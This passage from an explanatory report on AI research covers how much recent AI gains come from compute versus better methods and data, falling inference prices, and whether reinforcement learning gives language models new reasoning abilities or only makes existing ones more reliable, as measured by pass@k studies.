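Conversely, two models of the same size can use different rules. Zhao and colleagues trained small models on artificial English sentences, including statements to turn into questions. A model can learn the correct rule, which moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, or a shortcut based on word order, such as moving the first auxiliary verb. Both turn "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" For "The dog that can swim does bark", the correct rule gives "Does the dog that can swim bark?", while the shortcut gives "Can the dog that swim does bark?"

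All the questions in the training text fitted both rules, but the test used sentences on which the rules give different results. Models with three layers scored around 70%, so they followed neither rule consistently. Most models with six layers scored 100%, but some that differed only in their seed scored zero. These differences in score reflect differences in what the models had learned, because the test distinguishes the two rules. Few benchmarks for large language models can distinguish between possible rules in this way, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of AI models, says that determining which jumps in behaviour reflect real changes in mechanism is still an open problem.

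## How much of a gain comes from computing power, and how much from better methods?

A graph of score against model size is easiest to interpret when every model on it was trained the same way. In practice, a company's new flagship model usually has more training compute, better training text and a revised design, and its score reflects all of these. If compute explains most of a gain, the developers got the result early mainly by spending money sooner, and a forecaster who watched their budgets could have predicted it. Gains from better methods are harder to predict because they depend on what people will invent.

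### Effective compute

Researchers put the two on one scale by expressing a better method as the compute it saves. If a new method reaches the old method's score with a sixth of the training compute, its gain is a factor of six. Effective compute combines this gain with the real amount of calculation:

effective compute = physical compute × gain from better methods

A model trained with the new method is treated as if it had been trained with six times its actual compute. Methods include network design, the training procedure and the selection of training text. Anson Ho, who led several of the main studies on this question, calls them all "software" in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

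Because the two factors multiply, their logarithms add, and each factor's share of the growth is its share of the total logarithm. Suppose physical compute grows 5-fold a year and better methods save another 6-fold. Effective compute then grows 30-fold, and the methods' share is

log 6 / (log 5 + log 6) ≈ 53%

If better methods cut the compute needed by a factor of 3 instead of 6, effective compute grows 15-fold and methods account for about 41% of the gain. Halving the saving lowers their share by only 12 points, so a rough estimate of the saving can still give a usable split between methods and computing power.

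Published estimates mostly attribute a little under half of the gain to better methods, measured on a logarithmic scale. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, estimate that training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year, which gives methods 42% of the gain. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, split the growth in compute between chips and spending. They estimate that chips deliver 1.5 times as much compute per dollar each year, that spending grows 2.5-fold, and that methods again cut the compute needed to a third. Chips then account for 17% of the gain, spending for 38% and methods for 45%.

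### Matching an old score with less compute

Researchers measure how much computing power better methods save by choosing an old score and looking for later models that reached it with less training compute. The classic reference point is AlexNet's 2012 accuracy on photographs. Hernandez and Brown (2020) found that by 2019 an image classifier could match it with 97.7% less compute, a 44-fold saving in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) uses the 97.7% figure to explain why training costs fall.

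Ho and co-authors (2024) fitted a statistical model to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. As Tadepalli summarises the result, the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), which corresponds to a 2.7-fold reduction each year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) puts the total reduction in that study at about 22,000-fold, while the physical compute of training runs rose about ten million-fold. Better methods therefore accounted for about 38% of the growth in effective compute, measured on a logarithmic scale.

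Because benchmarks soon become too easy to follow one score for long, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined results from 38 benchmarks into a single ability scale, the approach behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They then assumed that a model's ability *C* depends on its training compute *F* as

*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*

Here *k* is how much ability rises with compute when the method stays the same, and *b* is the quality of the method. If *b* rises by Δ*b* in a year, the compute needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of exp(Δ*b*/*k*).

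To find *k*, the researchers needed families of models built with the same recipe at different sizes. Only three families had enough data, all versions of Meta's LLaMA. The average *k* was 0.168 and *b* rose by 0.297 a year, which implies a saving of about 6-fold a year. But LLaMA 2 alone implies about 4-fold and LLaMA 3.1 about 20-fold, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

Ho's own best guess in his essay is 10-fold a year. The methods' share for each estimate in the table is based on the assumption that physical compute grows 5-fold a year. The range for the 2024 study comes from a later calculation with updated data and is much wider than the original range.

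| Estimate | Saving per year | Range | Methods' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, image classifiers | 1.7-fold | – | 25% |
| Ho and co-authors (2024), language models | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 | 41% (20% to 72%) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, combined benchmarks | 6-fold | 1 to 50 | 53% (0% to 71%) |
| Ho's best guess | 10-fold | 2 to 50 | 59% (30% to 71%) |

The ranges are wide partly because companies rarely disclose training compute, so a trend line may be based on only a handful of models. In an extreme example from Ho, OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. A trend line drawn through these two models alone would imply that the compute needed for the same performance falls by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million, per year.

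The statistical models have a different weakness. Ho's 2024 study assumed that every laboratory had equally good methods at any given date, which is plainly false, and Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting this could make the estimated rate up to nine times slower. Ho still thinks the training compute needed for a given performance probably falls several-fold a year, because different approaches and individual comparisons support that conclusion. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scores much higher on MMLU than GPT-3 did with about the same training compute, which implies a 2- to 5-fold reduction a year. But companies also tune models for benchmarks, so some of that gain may not carry over to other work.

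### Savings that grow with scale

These estimates assume that a better method reduces the computing power needed by the same factor at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues tested that assumption on a small transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, by replacing its modern components with older ones and retraining it. Most of the modern components saved less than 2-fold in computing power. All the changes together, including the switch to transformers from the design that came before them, saved 7.9-fold, less than the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying the separate savings. Including published estimates for improvements they did not test raises the total to about 76-fold. The earlier study's figure of 22,000-fold is about 290 times as large.

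Most of the gap disappears if savings grow with compute. The LSTM, the older design, reads text one token at a time and carries a running memory forward. When researchers trained LSTMs and transformers at several sizes, the transformers needed about 8 times less compute to reach an easy target for the loss and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extending the curves suggests that even an early transformer would save about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels and 352-fold at 2023 levels.

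A second saving of this kind comes from better dividing compute between a larger model and more training text. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and others recommended putting most of it into model size, but in 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and others showed that model size and the amount of text should grow together. This correction saves little compute in small training runs, but reduces the compute needed about 3.7-fold at 2023 levels. Gundlach and colleagues account for a total saving of 3,360-fold since 2012, and these two changes make up 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

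If a new method's savings grow with scale, there is no single correct way to divide a gain between compute and methods. Suppose a model trained with the new method on *D* units of compute does as well as one trained with the old method on *D*^1.25. The new method then multiplies effective compute by 100 at 10^8 units and by 1,000 at 10^12 units. Moving from the old method with 10^8 units to the new method with 10^12 raises effective compute by a factor of 10^7.

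| Order of the calculation | Credit to compute | Credit to the method | Method's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add compute, then change the method | 10^4 | 10^3 | 43% |
| Change the method, then add compute | 10^5 | 10^2 | 29% |

Both calculations are correct. The difference between their results is a gain that requires both the new method and the extra compute, so it can't be credited to either one alone.

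The measured rate of progress also depends on which old method serves as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts models, which are transformers that use only some of their parts for each token. At any scale, this design needs about half the compute of an ordinary transformer. If each model in the series has more compute than the last but the same design, efficiency relative to an LSTM grows by about 63% a year without any new invention, while efficiency relative to an ordinary transformer stays constant.

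Using figures from an earlier version of the paper, Tadepalli calculates that savings independent of scale came to only 2.6-fold from 2012 to 2023, or about 9% a year. If compute grows 5-fold a year, better methods account for 5% of the gain at that rate, compared with 41% if the savings are 3-fold a year.

The savings in compute plausibly depend on scale, but the exact figures could easily change. The LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 calculations per training run, and the researchers extended the curves by a factor of about 100,000. The earlier version accounted for a total saving of 6,930-fold, twice the later figure. Genewein and colleagues still attribute most of the efficiency gain to many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs such as the transformer. Ho accepts that scale matters but notes that AI abilities have recently improved without much growth in training compute,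 which savings from scaling up cannot explain. He thinks better training data is the more likely cause.

### Better designs or better data?

Ho reached that view partly by comparing GPT-2, from 2019, with DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later. If methods had improved 10-fold a year, DeepSeek-V3's would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, but the two designs do not look different enough to account for that. The AI researcher Beren Millidge makes a similar argument in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*. Forecasters often use "algorithmic progress" to mean any gain that compute does not explain, and he considers the name misleading because much of that gain comes from better training text.

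Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared the gains from better model-building recipes and better training text at equal compute. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public recipe and one public text collection, then trained small models with combinations of the two and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. In runs of 10^19 calculations, the newest text reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12 compared with the 2019 text, while the newest recipe reduced it by a factor of 3.7 compared with GPT-2's.

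Multiplying these compute savings would give about 44-fold. Comparing the oldest recipe and text directly with the newest gives only 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. The savings therefore seem to overlap, as they did when Gundlach and colleagues combined several components, so multiplying separate effects would overstate how much methods have improved.

The result may not hold for large models. A small model has little capacity, so it gains a lot from carefully filtered text, while a large model may learn more from a larger, less filtered collection. The result also depends on the choice of benchmarks. The Pile, which includes scientific papers, computer code and patents, did worse than the older web text, probably because the tests were mainly multiple-choice questions in ordinary English.

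Better data can also seem to save compute that was actually used earlier, to train another model. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT kept 97% of the abilities of its teacher, BERT, with about 3% of BERT's training compute. Researchers usually count only the small model's training, which makes this look like a saving of more than 30-fold but leaves out the compute used to train BERT.

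### Giving older methods an equal chance

A new method can also look better because its inventors tuned it more carefully than the method they compared it with. Researchers often have to try many values to find good hyperparameters, which are training settings such as how much the model's numbers change after each batch of examples. *Running Fast, Standing Still*, which summarises reporting by *Science News*, describes several comparisons in which an apparent advance shrank or vanished.

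Generative adversarial networks produce images by training one network to fool another that tries to detect fakes. A 2018 study found that the original version performed as well as its successors when given more compute to search for good hyperparameters. In language modelling, researchers re-tuned the LSTM, a design from 1997, and it scored higher than newer rivals. A review of pruning, which shrinks a network by removing connections, found no improvement in a decade. In information retrieval, recent models did not beat one from 2009 on a standard test.

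These findings cast doubt on particular claims of progress, but they don't show that the field as a whole failed to advance. For example, the LSTM beat newer designs on the benchmarks of its day, but the transformer overtook it by a margin that seems to grow with compute. Researchers can't determine from a fair comparison at one size which method will be better at a much larger one. An inventor may discard a valuable idea because it brings no benefit in a small experiment.

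An optimiser is the rule that adjusts a model's numbers during training. Researchers long thought that a simple optimiser called SGD was inherently worse for transformers than a more elaborate one called Adam, but Teodora Srećković and others (2025) found only a very small difference once they chose suitable hyperparameters. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings could similarly reduce their estimate of the transformer's advantage over LSTMs, because few people have tuned LSTMs for large training runs.

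### The price of a fixed score

All of these savings are in training, whereas users pay for inference. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) collected the lowest available prices for language models from April 2024 to November 2025. They multiplied each model's price by the number of tokens it used on a benchmark to get the cost of running the whole test. For their main analysis, they kept only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price.

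| Benchmark | Yearly fall in the price of a fixed score | 90% interval | Part due to methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 3.2-fold |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 3.3-fold |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 | no estimate |

The last column comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Competition keeps their prices close to the cost of computing, so a fall in price mostly reflects cheaper chips or better methods. To isolate the effect of methods, the researchers removed the fall in chip costs, about 30% a year. On a logarithmic scale, methods explain about 70% of the overall fall in price on the science questions and 48% on the mathematics. In mathematics, competition between sellers explains most of the rest.

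Typical models improved more slowly than these best offers. When the analysis includes every open-weight model, the price of a fixed science score fell by a factor of only 1.2 a year, which is less than the improvement in chips alone. The programming estimate is based on 13 data points and is consistent with no fall in price.

Epoch AI's *AI inference price trends* reports that prices fall much faster, from 9-fold to 900-fold a year depending on the score. It compares prices per token, but newer models often write far more tokens before they answer, so answers don't always get cheaper when tokens do. The two analyses also cover different periods and different numbers of models. Both find that prices fall faster for high scores than for low ones.

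The cost of running the best available model has instead risen 3- to 18-fold a year. This can happen even if prices fall 10-fold, because if a slightly better score takes 100 times as much inference, the record score still costs ten times as much. On GPQA Diamond, adjusting for the price of each run roughly halves the estimated rate of progress among the best-value models. The adjustment doesn't change the estimate for the seven models that set records, but seven is too few to be conclusive.

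### When a saving changes what is feasible

One way to judge a saving in training compute is to convert it into years of growth in physical compute. If physical compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, a saving by a factor of *s* equals log *s* / log *g* years. At 5-fold annual growth, a 6-fold saving equals about 13 months. A laboratory without the better method could catch up in that time by building larger computers, so the saving mainly brings a result forward and lowers its cost.

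The waiting time gets much longer when budgets stop growing. If compute rose only as fast as chips improve, about 1.5-fold a year, it would take more than four years to match the same 6-fold saving. Matching the total saving of 3,360-fold that Gundlach and colleagues estimate would take 20 years instead of five. Better methods therefore extend what is feasible most when nobody can afford a much larger training run.

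Distillation can save a lot of money without raising the limit on what AI models can do. It gives a small model abilities that its teacher already has, which helps anyone who could not afford the teacher. But it doesn't by itself let a laboratory that has already trained the largest possible model go beyond that model's abilities. The switch from LSTMs to transformers did raise the limit, because the advantage of transformers was greatest in the largest training runs.

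Some methods make it possible to use more compute without saving any, and an estimate of effective compute can miss them almost entirely. Patel and Han think new model designs helped mainly in this way. As models and computer clusters grow, training can become unstable, run out of memory or become very slow. A change that prevents these problems may save no compute in a small experiment, where they don't occur, but a large run may be impossible to complete without it.

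Falling prices can also make a task affordable for more people. Genewein and colleagues assume that the compute cost of a fixed task falls 4-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 after six years and just under $1,000 after ten.

Methods that reduce the compute needed for training can also increase the compute needed for use. Ho estimates that early reasoning models gained as much on some science and mathematics tests as they would have from 10 times as much training compute, but they need far more inference compute for each answer.

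## Does reinforcement learning teach new abilities or make existing ones more reliable?

The reasoning models that companies began to release in 2024 owe much of their skill to reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts and gets a reward when one succeeds. Training with less compute makes a known ability cheaper to build, but reinforcement learning might produce new abilities, because a model that learns from its own attempts could find methods that appear nowhere in its training text.

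### How the training works

Training usually starts from a base model, a language model that has learned to predict text but has had no reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to the same problem, often eight, with some randomness so they differ. A program compares each final answer with the known solution, or runs the model's code through tests, and gives a reward of 1 or 0. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make the successful answers more likely and the failed ones less likely. This is repeated for thousands of problems, and nobody has to write out a solution or judge the reasoning.

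In GRPO, a widely used version of the method, the strength of each adjustment depends on the answer's advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If two of eight answers are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the model then learns nothing from the rewards on that problem. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will fail all eight attempts 92% of the time, so the hardest problems contribute least to the training. Go programs that train by playing against themselves don't have this difficulty, because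 one player wins every game.

The reward also comes only at the end, so a pointless detour in a successful answer gets as much credit as the decisive step. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) explain in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that some training methods instead score each reasoning step, which gives the model more frequent feedback.

OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 were much better at mathematics and programming than earlier language models. The way they reasoned was also surprising, because they listed cases and checked and revised their own work even though the rewards depended on little more than the final answer. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) write in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that language models were widely believed to have discovered these strategies themselves, as game-playing programs had earlier. That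 would be a surprising new capability, but if base models could already reason this way and training only made them do it more often, the surprise would mainly be the low cost.

### Counting attempts

Researchers give the base model more attempts at each problem to tell whether reinforcement learning taught a new ability or made an existing one more reliable. They measure pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* sampled answers to a problem is correct, averaged over a benchmark's problems. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy on a single attempt.

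One way to measure pass@100 would be to draw 100 answers and see whether any is right, but the result would depend heavily on luck. Researchers therefore draw a larger number of answers, *n*, count the correct ones, *c*, and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* answers out of *n*, and C(*n* − *c*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* wrong ones. The fraction is therefore the share of all groups of *k* that contain no correct answer. With four answers, one of them correct, there are six pairs and three contain only wrong answers, so pass@2 is 50%. Treating the observed success rate of 25% as the true one would give 1 − 0.75², or 44%. That shortcut gives too low an estimate on average. The formula is right on average because any *k* of the *n* answers are as good a test as *k* new ones.

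If a base model solves a problem 1% of the time, its chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts (pass@100) is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. If a trained model solves the same problem 63% of the time on its first attempt, it does as well with one sample as the base model does with 100. As with sudden jumps in score, the user gains a new ability only if checking 100 answers would be too much work.

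### Base models catch up

Yue and colleagues compared base models with versions trained with reinforcement learning. They tested mathematics, using models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, as well as programming and questions about images. The trained models did better on first attempts, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

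The two curves can cross because an average score doesn't show how successes are spread over problems. For example, a base model might have a 5% chance of solving each of 100 benchmark problems on any attempt. If training produces a model that always solves 60 of them and never solves the other 40, the first-attempt score rises from 5% to 60%. But with 100 attempts per problem, the base model would solve about 99 problems and the trained model would still solve 60.

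Similarly, during one of Yue's training runs, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell. The base model could also solve nearly all the problems from a 2024 competition that the trained model could solve. Pass@256 fell partly because trained models write less varied answers. But when Yue and colleagues increased the randomness of a trained model's answers to match the base model's, it still solved fewer problems than the base model over many attempts, so the loss of variety can't be the whole explanation.

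They also tested whether the base model would have been likely to write the trained model's solutions, using perplexity, which is low when a model gives high probability to each token of a text. The trained model's answers had low perplexity for the base model, about as low as the answers the base model was most likely to write. This suggests that the reasoning was not new, but the test covered only two problems, with 16 answers from each model.

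Distillation had a different effect. A model with 7 billion parameters that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning solved clearly more problems than its base model, even when both had many attempts. A model of that size could therefore hold abilities that reinforcement learning had not produced. The experiment doesn't show whether DeepSeek-R1's own, much larger base model already had those abilities or whether reinforcement learning created them at that scale.

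### Longer training and combined skills

Several groups replied that the reinforcement learning in these tests had been too short or had used the wrong problems. Liu and others trained a model for much longer in a project called ProRL. According to *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), the trained model could solve problems beyond its base model's limit on puzzles with letters arranged in a grid, which the base model did poorly on.

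*RL Grokking Recipe* also points out that the training problems behind such results usually come from large, mixed collections, which makes it hard to tell whether a strategy is new or how the model found it. The researchers therefore created families of artificial problems that call for strategies unlike those in the training text. On one family, a model trained in stages reached 100%. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce a reliable new skill in a controlled setting. It doesn't show how often this happens when a model trains on ordinary mathematics, where the training text already contains some version of most methods.

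Yuan and others (2025) proposed that models learn new skills by composing old ones, so a model that can already compute f(x) and g(x) learns to compute f(g(x)). Whether this counts as a new ability depends on how well the base model does the combined task. If the base model gets each function right half the time and mistakes are independent, it should get the combination right a quarter of the time, and four attempts would usually include a success. Only an improvement larger than these figures predict would show that the model had learned something about combining functions.

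However, greater reliability at each step can give a model a new ability on tasks with many steps, because the chances of success at each step multiply, as in the ten-step task. A model that gets each of 30 steps right half the time completes the whole chain about once in a billion attempts, which is more attempts than any laboratory could afford. If training raises its accuracy per step to 95%, it completes the chain 21% of the time.

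Cai and colleagues took a more direct approach to problems that a model never solves. They gave each model 256 attempts at every training problem and sorted the problems by how many attempts the first success took. For each model, they selected 10 problems it had barely solved and 10 just beyond its limit, trained it on a stronger model's written solutions to these 20 problems, and continued with ordinary reinforcement learning. They ran the cycle three times.

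On three sets of competition problems, five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters improved their pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the starting models. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. This is strong evidence that training can raise the starting model's limit, and that a few dozen well-chosen examples may be enough. But it is weak evidence about reinforcement learning alone, because the models also learned from the teacher's solutions, as Yue's distilled model had.

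### Twenty-nine problems

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) examined individual problems that a model seemed to have learned to solve. (A different team linked emergent abilities to loss.) They tested Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small base model for mathematics, on GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level word problems. They found 29 problems that the base model got wrong when it always chose the most likely next token, but got right after reinforcement learning. They then let the base model try each of these problems 64 times, choosing tokens with some randomness.

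The base model solved all 29 problems. It was right on 23.5% of single attempts, and its pass@k rose to 60% at four attempts, 91% at 16 and 100% at 64. The gains on these problems therefore required only solutions that the base model could already produce.

The "29 out of 29" result is less sweeping than it sounds. The base model could already solve these problems almost a quarter of the time, and it failed the original test because the rules allowed it only one fixed answer to each. The sample is also small, so even if the base model could never solve 10% of such problems, a random set of 29 would include none of them about one time in twenty. Harder problems would have better tested whether training adds anything new.

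In a related experiment, Du and colleagues found that much of the early gain came from putting answers in the required format. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which could already follow instructions, and graded its answers both strictly, requiring the correct answer in the format needed to earn the reward, and leniently, ignoring the format. After a short training run, strict accuracy rose from 5.0% to 17.5%, while lenient accuracy rose only from 27.5% to 30.8%. In one example, before this training, the model correctly worked out that the answer was 7 but got no credit because it left out the required tags.

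Lenient accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8% after 2,000 further steps, so longer training changed more than the format. Du and colleagues call this a modest but genuine gain in reasoning. Its size is uncertain because the intervals they give for similar scores are about 16 points wide. They also did not check whether the model could solve any problems it had been unable to solve before, so the gain may reflect greater reliability.

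One study compared reinforcement learning with few-shot prompting, which takes much less compute to bring out an ability. On GSM8K, a few solved examples raised a base model's accuracy from 39.6% to 74.8%, close to the 76.0% it reached after reinforcement learning without examples. On MATH-500, a selection of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark, examples raised accuracy from 36.0% to 45.2%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 61.4%. Prompting therefore produced nearly all of the gain from reinforcement learning on the easier GSM8K problems, but only about a third of it on MATH-500.

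Du and colleagues also found a small set of internal features, or recurring patterns of activity, that mattered for arithmetic. Removing them from a trained model lowered its lenient accuracy on GSM8K from 35.8% to 24.2%. The base model had these features too, but they faded as it wrote its answer, whereas they stayed active in the trained model. Holding them at a high level in the base model raised accuracy by only 6 points, compared with about 34 from reinforcement learning, so keeping the features active was not enough to reproduce the effect of training.

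### Finishing, reliability and reach

A reasoning model can also fail a test because it reaches the limit on how many tokens it may write, and an unfinished answer scores zero. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) therefore splits the gains from reinforcement learning into three parts. Finishing is the gain from answering within the limit, and reliability is the gain from being right more often once finished. Reach is the gain on problems that the starting model finished eight times and got wrong each time.

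Leaving reach aside, suppose a model finishes 60% of its answers and gets half of those right, for a score of 30%. After training, it finishes 90% and gets 60% of those right, for a score of 54%. Under Yang's formula, 18 of the 24 extra points come from finishing (30 percentage points more answers finished, 60% of them right) and 6 come from reliability. Calculating in the opposite order gives 15 and 9, so there is no single correct split, but finishing accounts for most of the gain either way.

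Yang, an independent researcher, compared 20 publicly released models with the models they were trained from. Eighteen had at most 7 billion parameters, and the other two had 14 and 32 billion. All the starting models could already write long chains of reasoning. Each model answered every problem in two physics sets and two mathematics sets eight times.

With limits of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing answers within the limit accounted for 82% of the change in scores. A higher limit often gave the starting models the same benefit as training. On problems where training had helped at the lower limit, the trained models scored 68% and the starting models scored 44% at that limit. With about 64,000 tokens, the starting models scored 80%. On these problems, training had mainly reduced the number of tokens needed, much as a higher pass@1 reduces the number of attempts needed.

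Sixteen of the trained models had learned under limits that rarely cut off their starting models' answers. On the main physics set, greater reliability added an average of 3.2 points to their scores, while finishing more answers added only 0.2. To find the source of this reliability, Yang examined a random sample of problems that the starting models solved in one to four of eight attempts. A language model compared a right answer from the trained model with a wrong one from its starting model and identified the step that made the difference. It found 26 such steps, and the starting models had written all of them in other attempts. In 17 cases, the step also appeared in wrong answers where the model didn't follow it through.

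Reach was much smaller, at most 2.1 points on any of the four sets. A model that solves a problem 10% of the time has a 43% chance of failing all eight attempts, so some of the problems that only the trained model solved are due to luck. To correct for this, Yang subtracted the problems that only the starting model solved.

Yang then examined 144 cases in which only the trained model had solved a physics problem. Yang gave the starting model 56 more attempts at each of 121 of these problems, and it solved 87. In another 22, the trained model's advantage disappeared when both models answered again, and in nine, the answers differed only in how they were written. That left three real gains. Yang read the other 23 cases without running more attempts and found two more, for a total of 5 out of 144, or 3.5%.

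These figures probably understate reach somewhat. The main physics set includes only problems that another small model could sometimes solve, although a harder set without this filter gave a similar limit of 1.8 points. Yang's definition also excludes problems that the starting model never solved but sometimes failed to finish. These problems account for about a tenth of the gain for models with generous token limits. When given 64,000 tokens, the starting models solved only 8% of the excluded problems gained through training. ProRL v2 is a later ProRL model that trained for 3,000 steps. Its reach would be 6.7 points instead of almost none if all such problems counted, and it had two of the five real gains in physics. The case for longer training is therefore stronger than the headline figure suggests, though it rests on very few problems.

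Yang also tried to add knowledge directly by training a model with 8 billion parameters on physics problems that it almost never solved, with help such as hints or a teacher's full solution. The teacher's solutions raised its success on the problems they covered from 12% to 59%, but on new problems it did 5 points worse than a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. This conflicts with the broader improvement that Cai and colleagues found in mathematics. Yang's run was short, with at most 60 updates to the model, and it also used a different subject and choice of examples, so the two experiments don't show which difference mattered.

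### A few different words

If reinforcement learning only makes likely answers more likely, a sampling method that does the same should produce the same gain without training. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, using Qwen3-4B-Base, a base model with 4 billion parameters. They sampled whole answers in proportion to the fourth power of their probability, so an answer that was twice as likely as another became 16 times as likely. On MATH-500, this raised accuracy from 71.1% to 73.5%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 84.4%. On harder competition problems, the sampling method gave no consistent gain. The model's most likely answer is often wrong, and making it more likely does not help. Reinforcement learning instead uses rewards to determine which answers to favour.

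Zhang and colleagues next asked how many of the trained model's choices matter. They combined the base and trained models on 120 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a high-school competition. When the models' most likely next tokens differed, which happened for about 4% of tokens, the researchers used the trained model's choice. Otherwise, they sampled from the base model. Accuracy was 10.0% for the base model, 19.3% for the trained model and 18.4% for the combination, so using the trained model's choice for those few tokens recovered about 90% of the gain from training.

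The trained model tended to begin with "Alright", and forcing the base model to do the same raised its accuracy to 13.2%, a surprisingly large effect for one word. Using fixed rules to copy the trained model's other habits lowered accuracy. For example, inserting "Wait" after certain formulas reduced it to 4.5%, although the trained model uses this word often. Training had apparently taught the model when to stop and check, which a simple rule could not reproduce.

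The researchers then drew hundreds of answers per problem in a separate run.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@64 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3% | 31.0% | 43.3% | 61.6% |
| After reinforcement learning | 19.8% | 39.4% | 51.9% | 61.4% |
| Hybrid | 19.0% | 41.7% | 54.7% | 67.5% |

The base model caught up with the trained model at 256 attempts, as in Yue's experiments, but the hybrid outperformed both. Its lead over the trained model is statistically clear, but its lead over the base model could be due to chance. Choosing one model at random for each whole answer did not help, so the benefit came from mixing the models within an answer. A model with 8 billion parameters showed the same pattern.

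The trained model's choices therefore seem to be better than its pass@256 indicates. Reinforcement learning improved some decisions but made the answers less varied, and over many attempts these effects cancelled out. The hybrid kept most of the better decisions and more of the variety. But it runs two models for every token, so with equal compute its lead would be smaller or might vanish.

### The limits of pass@k

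Guessing can make a weak model look capable when it has many attempts. On a multiple-choice question with four options, random guessing has a pass@16 of 99%. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guesses succeed less often, but they would still give a pass@256 of 23% and a pass@1,024 of 64%. Real models don't guess uniformly, and a wrong line of reasoning may be more or less likely than a random guess to end at the right number. Lucky guesses favour base models, because their answers are more varied. In Zhang's experiment, the base model gave an average of 9.4 different final answers in 16 attempts, compared with 8.0 for the trained model.

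Yue and colleagues checked whether the base models had reached correct answers by lucky guesses. They read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems that the models had solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, the base model had one for five of six problems, and the trained model for four of six. The base models also caught up with the trained models in programming, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass a whole set of tests. Guessing therefore can't explain the overall pattern, though it may have inflated the scores on AIME, where the researchers could check only a few problems.

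A score of zero is also hard to interpret, because the model might succeed with more attempts. If a model fails 256 times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, at the usual 95% confidence level. More attempts lower this limit but never bring it to zero. A claim that training added an ability, like any claim about capability, should therefore come with the number of attempts allowed.

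The largest uncertainty is whether these findings apply to frontier systems. The models in these experiments had between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, and most of them trained on mathematics for a short time by the standards of the leading companies. Yang found slightly more reach in four of the five largest models, but some of that came from how the models wrote their answers. Yue and colleagues suggested that more training, or training in which a model acts over many turns and sees the results, might produce new kinds of reasoning. Outsiders can't easily test this because they would need a frontier model from before its reinforcement learning, which companies rarely release.

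The tasks differ too. A competition problem has one short answer, and a small model can often reach it in a few hundred attempts. Frontier systems now work on programming and research tasks that would take a person hours, and those tasks are more like the 30-step chain.

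## Which experimental findings contradicted what researchers believed?

The dispute over reinforcement learning is about how much a known method adds. Other experiments surprised researchers because training had effects that they had thought impossible or that nobody had thought to ask about. These findings are the best candidates for what Morgan calls confoundment, a surprising result that existing theory cannot explain. Some of them stopped qualifying once someone explained them.

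### Double descent

Statistics textbooks warn against giving a model too many parameters. As the number of parameters grows, the model's error on new examples (the test error) should follow a U shape. It should fall at first because the model captures more of the real patterns in its data, then rise because the model also learns quirks specific to its training examples.

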